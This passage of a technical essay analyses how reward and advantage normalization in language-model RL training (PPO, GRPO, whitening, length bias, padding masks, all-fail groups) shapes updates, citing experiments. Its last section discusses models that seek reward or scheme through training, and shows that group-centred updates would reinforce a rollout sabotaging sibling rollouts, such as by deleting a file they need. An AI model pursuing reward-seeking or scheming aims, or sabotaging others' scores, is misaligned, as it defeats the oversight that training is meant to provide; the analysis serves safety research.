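$T$ is the output's length in tokens. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.95 both in Huang and colleagues' settings and in TRL's defaults.

Suppose every score rises by $c$ and the value function has not yet been trained on the new scores. At every token except the last, $V(s_{t+1})$ and $V(s_t)$ are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel in $\delta_t$. The last token has no later prediction to cancel the error, so $\delta_T$ rises by $c$ and the advantage at token $t$ rises by $c\lambda^{T-t}$.

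If $\lambda$ were 1, every token's advantage would rise by the same $c$, and centring over tokens would remove it. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an offset of 10 raises the last token's advantage by 10, the advantage 20 tokens earlier by 3.6, and the advantage 50 tokens earlier by 0.8. Centring subtracts the same number from every advantage, so these differences remain, and a token that leads to a quick ending gets more reinforcement than one followed by another long paragraph. This pushes the policy towards short outputs while the value function's predictions are too low, and towards long ones while they are too high.

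The 2019 program largely avoided this problem. Its value function initially predicted 0 everywhere, which was about right because the policy started as the pretrained model and the reward model had a mean of 0 on that model's outputs. The style tasks also used outputs of exactly 24 tokens. With a fixed length, the extra term depends only on a token's position, so it acts as a baseline and averages out.

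Stiennon and colleagues let output lengths vary, but they initialized the value function from the reward model's weights. Huang and colleagues did the same and credit the practice with better early updates to the policy. Lambert mentions another remedy, a warm-up that trains only the value function, on outputs that already have scores, before the policy starts to change. Both methods help the value function learn the right reward level early on. If a developer switched to a new reward model halfway through training without matching its reward level to the old one's, the value function would be wrong again until it learned the new level.

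### Reward whitening and the length of an output

Reward whitening of the 2019 kind raises a different problem. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the token rewards in the batch. Whitening with the mean restored turns each token reward $r_t$ into

$$\tilde r_t = w\,r_t + b, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = \mu\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Every token receives the constant $b$, whatever its content. The return from token $t$, meaning the sum of rewards from there to the end of the output, becomes

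$$\tilde G_t = w\,G_t + b\,n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of tokens from $t$ to the end.

There is a simple argument that reward whitening makes no difference. Suppose the value function learns to predict $wV(s_t) + b\,n_t$ instead of $V(s_t)$. The advantage is the return minus the prediction, so the $b\,n_t$ terms cancel and the advantage is $w$ times as large as before. Advantage whitening then divides out the $w$. The value function's loss, a squared error, is multiplied by $w^2$, which the developer can undo by changing the weight of that loss. On this argument, a well-trained value function and suitable settings can achieve anything that reward whitening does. The argument also covers generalized advantage estimation, because its formula is linear in the rewards and predictions.

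A similar argument applies to normalizing the reward model. Multiplying both its scores and the KL penalty's coefficient by $w$ multiplies the whole reward by $w$, and the later steps remove that factor. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 4, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 on the raw scores is equivalent to 0.05 on scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Scaling the scores without changing the coefficient does affect training, because it changes the size of the penalty relative to the scores.

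One weak point in the argument about reward whitening is that the program recomputes $w$ and $b$ for every minibatch, while the value function learns one set of predictions over many minibatches. With 512 or 1,024 outputs per minibatch, as in the 2019 experiments, the statistics should be fairly stable, and the value function can fit their typical values. With small minibatches, the value function's targets keep shifting.

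The other weak point is $n_t$, the number of tokens remaining. The value function has to predict it, but in ordinary text generation it depends on tokens the policy has not yet written. The value function can learn the average remaining length but cannot determine the length of a particular output in advance.

Whitening token rewards can give a shorter output a higher return even when the reward model scores both outputs equally. Suppose a batch has two outputs, one of 2 tokens and one of 4, each with a reward of 1 on its last token and no KL penalty. The six token rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Whitening them and then adding the mean back turns each 1 into 1.75 and each 0 into −0.37. The short output's return is 1.75 − 0.37, or about 1.37. The long output has three of the −0.37 tokens, so its return is about 0.63.

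| Final reward of each output | Whitened return, 2 tokens | Whitened return, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 11 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

Adding 10 to both final rewards reverses the result. The standard deviation of the token rewards is then above 1, $b$ is positive, and each extra token adds about 3 points. At a final reward of 2.12, the standard deviation is exactly 1, so whitening leaves every reward unchanged and the two outputs tie.

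A perfectly trained value function does not fix this. If the policy writes the short and the long output equally often, the best prediction at the start is the average return. With a final reward of 11, that average is 11, and the short and long outputs have advantages of about −3 and +3 at the token where they diverge. Without reward whitening, both advantages would be 0. With a final reward of 1, the advantages are 0.37 and −0.37. If the first token determines which output the policy will write, the later tokens have advantages of 0. Whitening the six advantages then turns the two nonzero ones into ±1.73 in both cases, but with the signs swapped. The value function removes the predictable part of the length effect but leaves the part that depends on the policy's own choices, which is the part training acts on.

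At more realistic lengths the effect per token is smaller. Suppose every output has about 50 tokens and a score of 4.5, the score of an example completion shown by Huang and colleagues. The constant then penalizes each extra token by the equivalent of 0.033 points on the raw scale, or a third of a point for ten tokens. If the same reward model scored everything 9.5 points higher, ten extra tokens would gain about 2.7 points. The sign changes at a score of about 7, roughly the square root of the length. In real batches, differences between scores will often outweigh the length term, but whether that term favors longer or shorter outputs still depends on an offset that the reward model's training never fixed.

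Two features of the 2019 program kept this effect small. All outputs in each style task had the same length, so the value function could learn $b\,n_t$ from position alone. The mean score also started near 0, so $b$ did too. The risk is greater for programs that kept reward whitening after they began letting the policy decide when to end an output. Huang and colleagues made reward whitening optional and compared runs with and without it, as discussed in the next section.

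### Which positions count towards the mean

When outputs have different lengths, programs pad the shorter ones with filler tokens to make every row the same length. Including the filler in the mean and standard deviation changes the results.

The whitening function in OpenAI's 2019 code has no mask to mark positions to ignore, because the outputs had no padding. TRL 0.8.3 used the same mean-restoring function with a mask, and the example above assumes one. Lambert's course code also masks the advantages. The function that Huang and colleagues print has no mask, although their outputs do have padding, so whether padding is included depends on which values the surrounding code passes to the function.

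Forgetting the mask has different effects at different stages, and for advantages it keeps offsets from cancelling fully. Suppose an offset of 10 has reached the advantages of all six real tokens in the two-output batch, and the two filler positions hold zeros. The mean over all eight positions rises by only 7.5, so subtracting it leaves each real token with a surplus of 2.5, and the update makes every token the policy wrote a little more likely, good or bad.

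For rewards, leaving out the mask can hide the length effect. If the program also adds the constant $b$ to the filler and counts it in the returns, each output gets four constants and the returns are equal again. If the filler affects only the mean and standard deviation, the preference for length remains, though the numbers change somewhat. Lambert lists incorrect masking among the hardest bugs in this kind of training, because the program runs normally but learns the wrong thing.

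### Fixed scores for unfinished outputs

A reward model trained on complete texts can't reliably score a text that stops in the middle. Huang and colleagues explain that their reward model learns only from its score at the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of an output, and that its scores at other tokens are close to arbitrary, though almost always negative. An output that reaches the length limit without this token therefore has no properly defined score.

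Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 solution was to replace the score with a fixed reward of −1 for any style continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and for any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. Every summary from the published model ended properly, so Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 program did the same for summaries with no end-of-sequence token.

A fixed score does not move when the other scores do. Suppose a group has three outputs to one prompt. The reward model scores the two complete outputs 2 and 3, and the unfinished one gets a fixed −1. The table shows the whitened values as the reward model's level changes.

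| Offset on the reward model's scores | Scores, the unfinished output last | Whitened values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, −1 | 0.39, 0.98, −1.37 |
| −5 | −3, −2, −1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| +100 | 102, 103, −1 | 0.70, 0.72, −1.41 |

Without an offset, the unfinished output ranks last and training discourages it. Subtracting 5 points from the reward model's scores keeps the two complete answers in the same order but moves the unfinished output to first place, so training makes the policy more likely to hit the length limit.

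A large positive offset causes a different problem. It puts the two complete outputs so far above the unfinished one that the gap between their whitened values shrinks from 0.59 to 0.02. The update then almost entirely encourages finishing and barely favors the better of the two complete answers.

The severity of a −1 penalty score depends on the normalization. With the 2019 scaling, −1 is one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average score. If those scores are normally distributed, about 16% of the pretrained model's complete outputs would score below −1. Once the policy's outputs average 2 with the same spread, only about one in a thousand would. A fixed penalty score becomes harsher as the policy improves.

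The 2020 shift puts the average reference summary at 0, but scores can vary widely between posts. Huang and colleagues print one post with the scores that their largest reward model gave to several summaries. The human reference scored −1.7, and the summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4. A fixed −1 for an unfinished summary would have been higher than both, so early in training, on posts like this one, the penalty would have acted as a bonus. After reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter policy scored 2.9, so by then the penalty would have worked as intended. This is only one post, and Huang and colleagues report that their trained models did learn to end their summaries.

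TRL's current PPO trainer instead keeps the reward model's score for an unfinished output and subtracts a constant from it, set by `missing_eos_penalty`. The default is no penalty, but Hugging Face recommends using one, and its example commands set it to 1. Suppose the reward model scores the unfinished output 1.5. With the penalty, the three scores are 2, 3 and 0.5. Subtracting 5 from every score the reward model gives makes them −3, −2 and −4.5, and the whitened values stay the same. A constant offset therefore cancels again, but the ranking now depends on a score at a token where the reward model had no training. If the reward model gave the unfinished output a 5, it would still rank first after a penalty of 1.

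## What training experiments find when the normalization changes

The derivations above show which changes to the scores can affect the weights, but not how much this matters for the finished model. None of the researchers discussed here ran the obvious experiment of adding a constant to every score, training again and comparing the results. They changed the normalization instead, so their results give direct evidence on how an output's reinforcement depends on the rest of its batch, but only indirect evidence on reward levels.

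### Whitened rewards and shorter summaries

Huang and colleagues ran the oldest of these comparisons in 2024, as part of their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. They used PPO to train models from Pythia, an open family of language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with and without whitening the token rewards. GPT-3.5 then compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

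So reward whitening mainly changed how long the summaries were. It is harder to tell whether it made them worse, because the trained models won more often when they wrote longer summaries, and Huang and colleagues left open whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased toward length.

The direction of the change fits the token-length arithmetic in the previous section, where reward whitening penalized extra tokens in outputs of about 50 tokens if the average score was between 0 and roughly 7. Summaries in this study had at most 53 tokens, and the scores Huang and colleagues report for their trained policies' summaries, from 0.65 to 4.5, fall within that range. With scores well above 7, the same code should have produced longer summaries. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the reward level, so their results don't establish whether the arithmetic explains the change. The results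 for the smallest model are also hard to interpret, because two of its runs ended up producing run-together strings of words that got high scores from the reward model but beat the reference summaries less than 20% of the time.

### Comparing an output with its group or with the whole batch

Group whitening compares an output only with other answers to the same prompt. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that this trains a policy to beat its own other answers to each prompt, which need not make its answers good by any wider standard. Their method, which Swift's documentation describes, whitens over the whole batch, typically a thousand outputs or more. They compared it with GRPO on several tasks.

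| Test | Group whitening (GRPO) | Batch-wide whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2024, the 30 questions used for training | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2025 after that training, one attempt each | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024 after training on the MATH dataset | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| MATH-500 after the same training | 73.00 | 72.00 |

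For the chat benchmark, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 varied prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. GRPO drew four outputs per prompt and batch-wide whitening drew one, so the runs differed in more than the normalization. The two methods tied on the benchmark. GRPO's training reward rose faster, but its policy also moved further from the starting model, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model.

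The result that looks most dramatic comes from training on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. GRPO answered almost all of them correctly but none of the 2025 questions, which Hu and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. But GRPO scored 95% on the training questions, against 71% for batch-wide whitening, and a policy with a higher training score has memorized more, whatever normalization it used. Comparing the two at equal training scores, as Huang and colleagues compared methods at equal summary lengths, would show whether batch-wide whitening generalizes better or only learns more slowly.

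The experimenters also report that the batch-wide policy solved 40% of the 2025 questions when given 16 attempts at each. This is hard to reconcile with its 2.5% success rate on single attempts. If attempts are independent, an average success rate of 2.5% can rise to at most 33% with 16 attempts, so at least one of the two figures must be very noisy.

Batch-wide whitening had its best result on the logic puzzles. GRPO kept up on puzzles with two or three characters, fell behind from four onwards, and did worst on puzzles with eight, which were harder than any in training. The gaps in the last two rows are small. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so 2.08 points is less than one question.

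All the comparisons in the table change the mean and the divisor together. Hu and colleagues also tested the mixed form that Swift's documentation describes, which uses the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. The mixed form averaged 24.10% accuracy across several competitions, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO. The mixed-form run also used a different penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the normalization may not explain all of the improvement.

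Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, isolated the effect of the divisor more cleanly. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with 128 prompts and eight outputs per prompt in each round. Every run in this comparison subtracted the group mean. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than dividing by each group's own. They show this result in training curves, without a table of final scores.

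These results favour using the batch's standard deviation, but they don't show that the batch mean is the better baseline to subtract. Subtracting the batch mean worked badly in a search task.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to add words to search queries and to the documents being searched, so a search engine would match them better. Each rewritten text received an NDCG score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. Some queries are hard whatever the policy writes, so under batch whitening the outputs for one query often got advantages that were all positive or all negative, which is the easy-and-hard-prompt problem from the algebra.

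On NFCorpus, a collection of nutrition and medical texts, the untrained model scored 0.363 with a keyword search engine and 0.371 with one that compares text embeddings. The best setting, which centred the scores within each group without dividing them, scored 0.403 and 0.384. Three other settings, including group whitening and batch whitening, scored between 0.364 and 0.376 with keywords and between 0.348 and 0.374 with embeddings. Batch whitening barely improved on the untrained model with keywords and scored below it with embeddings.

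Group centring alone does not explain this gap either. The best setting also multiplied the advantages by fixed weights that differed for queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents. Irrelevant documents fill most of each batch, and without the weights they dominated the update. Group centring without those weights was one of the three settings that did badly.

In this task, the other samples in the batch also affect the raw scores. The program repeatedly picks one version of each document at random, ranks the results for every version of each query, and averages the scores over these draws. A rewritten query's score therefore depends on which rewritten documents are being ranked. The earlier proof that centring leaves the average update direction unchanged doesn't cover scores that depend on the rest of the batch.

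Olaleye and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage to using batch statistics. Their method trains with several rewards at once and differs from an earlier method, GDPO, in two ways. It normalizes each reward over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, and it removes the correlations between the rewards before adding them up. To separate the effects of the two changes, they ran a control that normalized over the batch but did not remove the correlations.

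Olaleye and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software functions, with one reward for accuracy and one for valid format. Each step used eight prompts with four outputs each. Averaged over training and three random seeds, the weighted reward, out of a maximum of 1.5, was 0.986 for GDPO, 0.972 for the full method and 0.965 for the control. The control differed from GDPO only in using batch statistics, and it scored 0.021 lower, about three times the 0.006 by which a repeated run with the same seed varied. On a mathematics task the control trailed GDPO by only 0.004. The researchers say the control "weakly suggests" batch normalization as the cause, and that caution seems right given three seeds and one small model.

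Prompt mix and batch size may explain much of the disagreement. The batch mean works poorly when scores differ much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt, as in the search task. When rewards are right-or-wrong and the policy solves each prompt about half the time, scores vary widely between answers to the same prompt, and differences between prompts matter less. The noise from differences between prompts also shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. Other things being equal, it would be nearly six times as large in Olaleye and colleagues' batches of 32 as in batches of about a thousand, the size for which Hu and colleagues recommend batch-wide whitening. Group centring is not possible with only one output per prompt, which is what Hu and colleagues used for the chat benchmark, so the batch mean is then the natural choice for a method without a value function.

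### When the coding of right and wrong seems to matter

Hu and colleagues advise developers who use plain batch-wide whitening to score a right answer 1 and a wrong one −1, and say their mixed form works equally well with 1 and 0. Liu, Liu and colleagues similarly found in their runs that group whitening worked under every reward setting, while batch whitening improved more steadily when the reward scale was large.

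Both reports seem to contradict the algebra, by which whitened scores are the same under either coding. For Hu and colleagues' plain method, the answer lies in the KL penalty, which they subtract from the score before they whiten. If $r$ is the score, $K$ the accumulated penalty from a given token to the end of the output, and $\beta$ its coefficient, the recoded quantity is

$$(2r - 1) - \beta K = 2\Big(r - \frac{\beta}{2}K\Big) - 1.$$

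After whitening, this is the original coding with half the KL penalty. Under their formula, any benefit of symmetric rewards therefore comes from weakening the penalty, and a developer could get the same result by halving $\beta$. Hu and colleagues base the advice on the experience of open-source users, without a measured comparison.

In the mixed form, the KL penalty is a separate loss term that isn't whitened, so both codings give the same update. This agrees with their advice that either coding works. The scale effect in Liu, Liu and colleagues' runs would likewise have to come from some part of the program that whitening doesn't affect.

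### How the success of the batch sets the size of the signal

As a policy gets better at its training problems, its outputs receive more similar rewards. The standard deviation of those rewards falls, so dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences.

Suppose a batch has 128 prompts with eight outputs each, as in Liu, Liu and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the policy has the same chance of getting each prompt right. The table gives the average squared multiplier over the batch, a rough measure of how strongly the batch updates the policy.

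| Success rate | Batch centring only | Group whitening | Batch whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |

At a 99% success rate, a batch has about ten wrong answers. Centring alone gives each of them a multiplier of −0.99, while batch whitening gives each about −9.95 because nearly all the other answers were right. Group whitening lies in between, since groups whose eight answers are all correct contribute nothing and only groups with a mistake get a full-strength update.

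Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this by removing only the division from batch whitening. On easy problems, the policy soon answered almost everything consistently and the standard deviation of the rewards dropped quickly. Training without the division was then more stable and reached higher accuracy. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and the two versions performed about the same. This is direct evidence of batch dependence, because the effect of the same right or wrong answer depended on how many other answers in the batch were right.

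Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found the same pattern with a value function and only one output per prompt. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve and trained on them for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 outputs each. A sound recipe should reach almost perfect training scores on such a small set, so a failure points to a problem with the optimization. After fixing several other faults, they removed batch whitening of the advantages. The training reward stayed about the same, but accuracy on held-out AIME 2025 questions held up better. The largest advantages also stayed small, whereas they had grown throughout training with whitening.

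Qi and colleagues explain that advantages should shrink towards zero near the optimum, so that updates to an already good policy fade out. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents this and turns leftover errors in the value function into large updates. They also object to centring, because it can make an output's advantage negative even though the output did better than the value function predicted. For example, advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.3, so centring makes the first two negative. Their experiment removed centring and scaling together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

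On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the normalization brought only a modest gain. Qi and colleagues think this is because training had not yet converged. That fits the table above, where the gap between whitening and centring is widest near mastery. Two other comparisons, with 30-billion-parameter models, don't help settle the question because the new recipe also differs from the old one in a second respect.

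That second change matters for reward levels. Qi and colleagues keep the value function's predictions within the known range of the rewards, such as 0 to 1 for right-or-wrong scores. Without centring, the value function alone must account for the reward level. If a developer added 100 to every score and moved the range to 100–101, every prediction would rise by 100 and every advantage would stay the same from the first update. If the developer forgot to move the range, the predictions could never approach the scores, and every output would get a large positive advantage whatever its quality.

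These results seem to conflict with Hu and colleagues' claim that batch whitening prevents overfitting, partly because Hu and colleagues compared it with group whitening and Qi and colleagues compared it with no normalization. But the size of the push can't explain Hu and colleagues' result, since the table shows that batch whitening pushes harder than group whitening once most answers are right. Slower learning could explain it, because subtracting the batch mean adds noise from the differences between prompts, and a policy that learns 30 questions more slowly also memorizes them more slowly.

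The optimizer may hide some of these effects. At its usual settings, Adam averages gradient sizes over about a thousand updates, so it compensates for most of a slow decline in the gradients but little of a sudden one. The damage from whitening near mastery could therefore depend on how quickly the policy gets there.

### Groups in which every output fails

With right-or-wrong scores, a group of outputs that all fail contributes nothing to the update. Many training programs also add small extra rewards, such as for a tidy format or a useful intermediate step. When every output in a group fails, the outputs differ only in these small rewards, and group whitening scales those differences up to the same variance as in any other group.

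Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can go. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding an object and putting it away. Each game was capped at 30 to 50 steps, and the models played four games per task. A success earned a reward of 10 and a failure 0, with a penalty for invalid actions.

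Wang then added a reward for prediction. At every step the policy predicted a few facts about its next observation, such as where it would be, and a rule-based program checked the prediction. The reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole game these rewards add up to at most 0.1 in either direction, or 1% of the reward for success, so if only total reward counted, the addition would hardly matter.

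In all three models, success on the validation games rose at first and then fell to zero, by step 30 for the 1.7B model, step 48 for the 8B and step 85 for the 4B. Prediction accuracy reached 100%, and every game ran to the step limit. The policies had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Wang calls this the dark room, after an old puzzle in neuroscience about why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in the dark.

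Whitening causes this. If all four games fail with the same task score $C$, the total score of game $i$ is $C + 0.1\,s_i$, where $s_i$ is the accumulated change in prediction accuracy in that game. Group whitening removes $C$ and the factor 0.1 and leaves $(s_i - \bar s)/\sigma_s$, where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four values of $s_i$. The update would be the same if the prediction reward were one tenth as large, or if the failure score were −100 instead of 0.

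The table shows an illustrative group of four games, first with all of them failing and then with game A succeeding instead.

| Game | Score if all fail | Whitened | Score if A succeeds | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −1.18 | 10.02 | 1.73 |
| B | 0.04 | −0.39 | 0.04 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.09 | −0.57 |

Game D fails in the same way in both cases. When the other games fail too, training strongly reinforces D for its slightly better predictions. When A succeeds, training discourages D almost exactly as much as B and C. In ALFWorld, successes were rare enough that all-fail groups were common. The policy drifted towards predictable behaviour, which led to fewer successes and more all-fail groups. These groups reinforced the drift until the policy never succeeded.

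Removing the division by the group's standard deviation, and changing nothing else, raised final success on the 4B model from 0% to 51.6%. Without the prediction reward, ordinary GRPO reached 49.5% and centring alone reached 52.6%. The prediction reward therefore made almost no difference when the scores were centred but not scaled.

Weaker remedies worked less well. Wang tried fading out the prediction reward during training, but the policy still collapsed when the coefficient had fallen only from 0.1 to 0.068. It didn't recover in the last 30 or so steps, when the coefficient was below 0.01. Normalizing the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution avoided the collapse but ended at 31.2%.

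These are single runs, measured on 32 validation games at a time, and Wang estimates the noise in each measurement at about 8.4 percentage points. The differences between 49.5%, 51.6% and 52.6% are therefore within the noise, but the difference between 0% and 51.6% is far outside it. He tested only groups of four, and it is unclear how much larger groups would help. It would be less common for every attempt in a larger group to fail, but when that happened, whitening would still stretch the differences between their rewards to full size.

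He measured whitened advantages of 5 to 7 in all-fail groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Four whitened values can't exceed 1.73, so the program must have normalized over many more than four numbers, presumably the individual steps of all four games. The mechanism would be the same, but the explanation in terms of four total scores is a simplification.

Liu, Li and colleagues describe a similar failure in the search task. When all the rewritten versions of a text were equally good, their scores differed only because the program estimated them from random draws, with a variance of about 0.00001. Group whitening scaled those differences up to a standard deviation of 1, so training reinforced some outputs and discouraged others at random. This is one reason they removed the division by the standard deviation. In ALFWorld the small differences consistently pushed training away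 from the task, whereas in the search task they were pure noise.

Magnifying small differences can also be harmless or useful. In Wang's ordinary GRPO runs, the penalty for invalid actions presumably differed between failed games as well, and those runs didn't collapse. Avoiding invalid actions is a step towards solving the task, so magnifying differences in that penalty would push the model towards a solution.

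The opposite problem arises when the scores in a group don't differ. Wang also built a game of rooms and devices with hidden rules, in which a policy that picks valid actions at random succeeds 7.7% of the time. The 1.7B model, trained with ordinary GRPO, stayed at that level. Its gradient norm was only about 0.05, because in most groups every attempt failed in the same way and group centring left nothing to learn from. The 4B model, trained the same way, had gradients about 20 times as large and reached 26.6%, then stopped improving.

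Batch centring would have given many of those tied groups nonzero advantages, since some other prompt in the batch would often have succeeded. Olaleye and colleagues list this as one possible reason their method reached a higher training reward than GDPO with three or four rewards, but they did not run the control in that setting. The nonzero advantages average to zero over the outputs the policy might have written, so there is no algebraic reason to expect a lasting gain from them.

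## Which aims training would select for

The policies in those experiments didn't need aims. If a more capable model came to choose its outputs for the sake of the training signal, it would matter which part of the signal it pursued. Most of the arguments on this question are about which motives would produce behaviour that training keeps.

### Motives that training would keep

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by Alex Mallen published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a family of such motives. Mallen pictures training as a chain of causes in which an action brings a reward, the reward leads to an update, and the updated weights determine how the model behaves once people use it. He calls this last step having influence through deployment. A motive is fit if the behaviour it produces survives this process. A fitness-seeker wants something at or just before the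 end of the chain.

The most familiar of these aims is to get high reward on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match one transcript. If a model writes a program and then earns a separate reward for reporting flaws in it, the writing and the reporting are two episodes. A model with this aim would expose its own earlier mistakes to earn the second reward.

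Another member wants high return on each action. The return at step $t$ is the reward from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and $\gamma$ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, and a model that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two models can behave differently when rewards arrive at several steps.

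A deployment influence seeker wants to be the model that developers end up using, and it would give up reward for that. If developers truthfully offered the maximum reward for some harmful act, a model that wanted reward on the episode would accept, but a deployment influence seeker would refuse because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

Mallen argues that selecting for good behaviour in training often doesn't determine which motives a model develops, because several kinds of motive produce nearly the best behaviour available. Besides fitness-seekers, these include schemers, which behave well in training only as a means to some long-term goal of their own, and patchworks of narrower habits that together score well. The outcome then depends on which of these is easiest for training to produce.

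Mallen thinks two features favour fitness-seekers. They have a single simple goal that applies to every task, so every task can reinforce it. They also need no extra reasoning, whereas a schemer needs a thought such as "seek reward only because it serves my plan", which might fade because it never changes a decision during training. Mallen adds that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise at all.

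In an appendix he describes a zero-sum reward seeker, which wants its reward to be high relative to that of other possible outputs to the same or similar prompts. A GRPO group is a small sample of those outputs, so this is a published description of the standing seeker.

One of his arguments about return also supports the standing seeker. Return lies between reward and the update, so when reward and return favour different behaviour, training selects for the motive aimed at return. In a recipe that centres scores, the advantage is even closer to the update, so by the same reasoning a standing seeker should do as well as a raw-score seeker when their aims agree and better when they don't.

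### Four actions in a group of four

The difference is easiest to see in a group of four rollouts whose rewards are centred but not scaled. The table gives the effect of four actions that one rollout might take while the other three behave as before.

| Action | Change in own raw score | Change in own advantage | Change in the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise own score by 4 | +4 | +3 | +4 |
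| Raise all four scores by 4 | +4 | 0 | +16 |
| Lower the other three scores by 4 each | 0 | +3 | −12 |
| Gain 3 while the others gain 4 each | +3 | −0.75 | +15 |

In the last row, the group's mean rises by 15/4 = 3.75, so a rollout that gains 3 falls by 0.75 relative to the mean.

A raw-score seeker has no reason to lower its siblings' scores. It would value raising everyone's score as much as improving its own answer, and it would accept a gain of 3 even if its siblings gained more. A standing seeker would value sabotaging its siblings as much as improving its own answer, be indifferent to a change that raises every score equally, and avoid any action that helps its siblings more than itself.

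Training reinforces what a standing seeker would prefer, whatever the policy's own aims are. Suppose one of four rollouts edited the settings of a shared grader so that all four answers got 1,000 extra points. Its advantage would not change, so the extra points would not make the edit more common. If it instead deleted a file that the other three needed, and each of them lost 4 points, the update would reinforce the deletion as strongly as it would reinforce an answer that scored 4 points higher, with or without scaling.

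Competition can disappear from the update in the same way. *Agon* (2026) trains a model against a rival under four conditions that vary competition and information exchange independently. One of these conditions provably has no effect under group-relative normalization.

### What happens when rollouts affect each other

The table describes a single rollout deviating, but over many updates the deviation spreads. Suppose every output normally scores 5, and the policy sometimes takes an action that lowers each sibling's score by 4 points. If one rollout in a group of four does this, the scores are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are 3, −1, −1 and −1. If two do it, the scores are 1, 1, −3 and −3, and the advantages are 2, 2, −2 and −2. In both cases the rollouts that took the action score 4 points higher than those that didn't, so training keeps making it more likely. Once all four do it, every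 score is −7 and every advantage is 0, so training stops reinforcing the action.

An honest improvement that raises a rollout's own score from 5 to 9 produces the same advantages as the sabotage at every stage. With one improver, the scores are 9, 5, 5 and 5, and the advantages are 3, −1, −1 and −1. With two, the advantages are 2, 2, −2 and −2. But this policy ends with an average score of 9 instead of −7.

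Centring is supposed to leave the average direction of the update unchanged, so something in the proof must fail here. The proof assumed that one rollout cannot affect another's reward, which made the other scores independent of the output's gradient. Gao and colleagues work out what replaces the result without that assumption. For an output $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be the score it can expect for itself, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total score its groupmates can expect when $y$ is among them. (They call the second quantity the externality, the economists' word for an effect on others.) Write $g(y)$ for the gradient of the output's log-probability, $G$ for the group size and $J$ for the policy's average score within its group. Then

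$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\,g(y)\big],$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\mu)\,g_i\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{\text{ext}(y)}{G-1}\Big)\,g(y)\Big].$$

When rollouts can't affect one another, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every output and averages out, so both lines point in the same direction. When they can, the true gradient of the average score gives an output's effect on its groupmates a weight of +1, while the centred update gives it a weight of $-1/(G-1)$. Centring therefore credits an output for lowering its groupmates' scores and penalizes it for raising them. The sabotage lowers the group's total score by 12 points, so the true gradient would discourage it with a weight of −12. The centred update encourages it with a weight of $\frac{3}{4}\big(0 + \frac{12}{3}\big) = 3$.

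A plain update with no baseline would ignore the effect on groupmates altogether and neither encourage nor discourage the sabotage.

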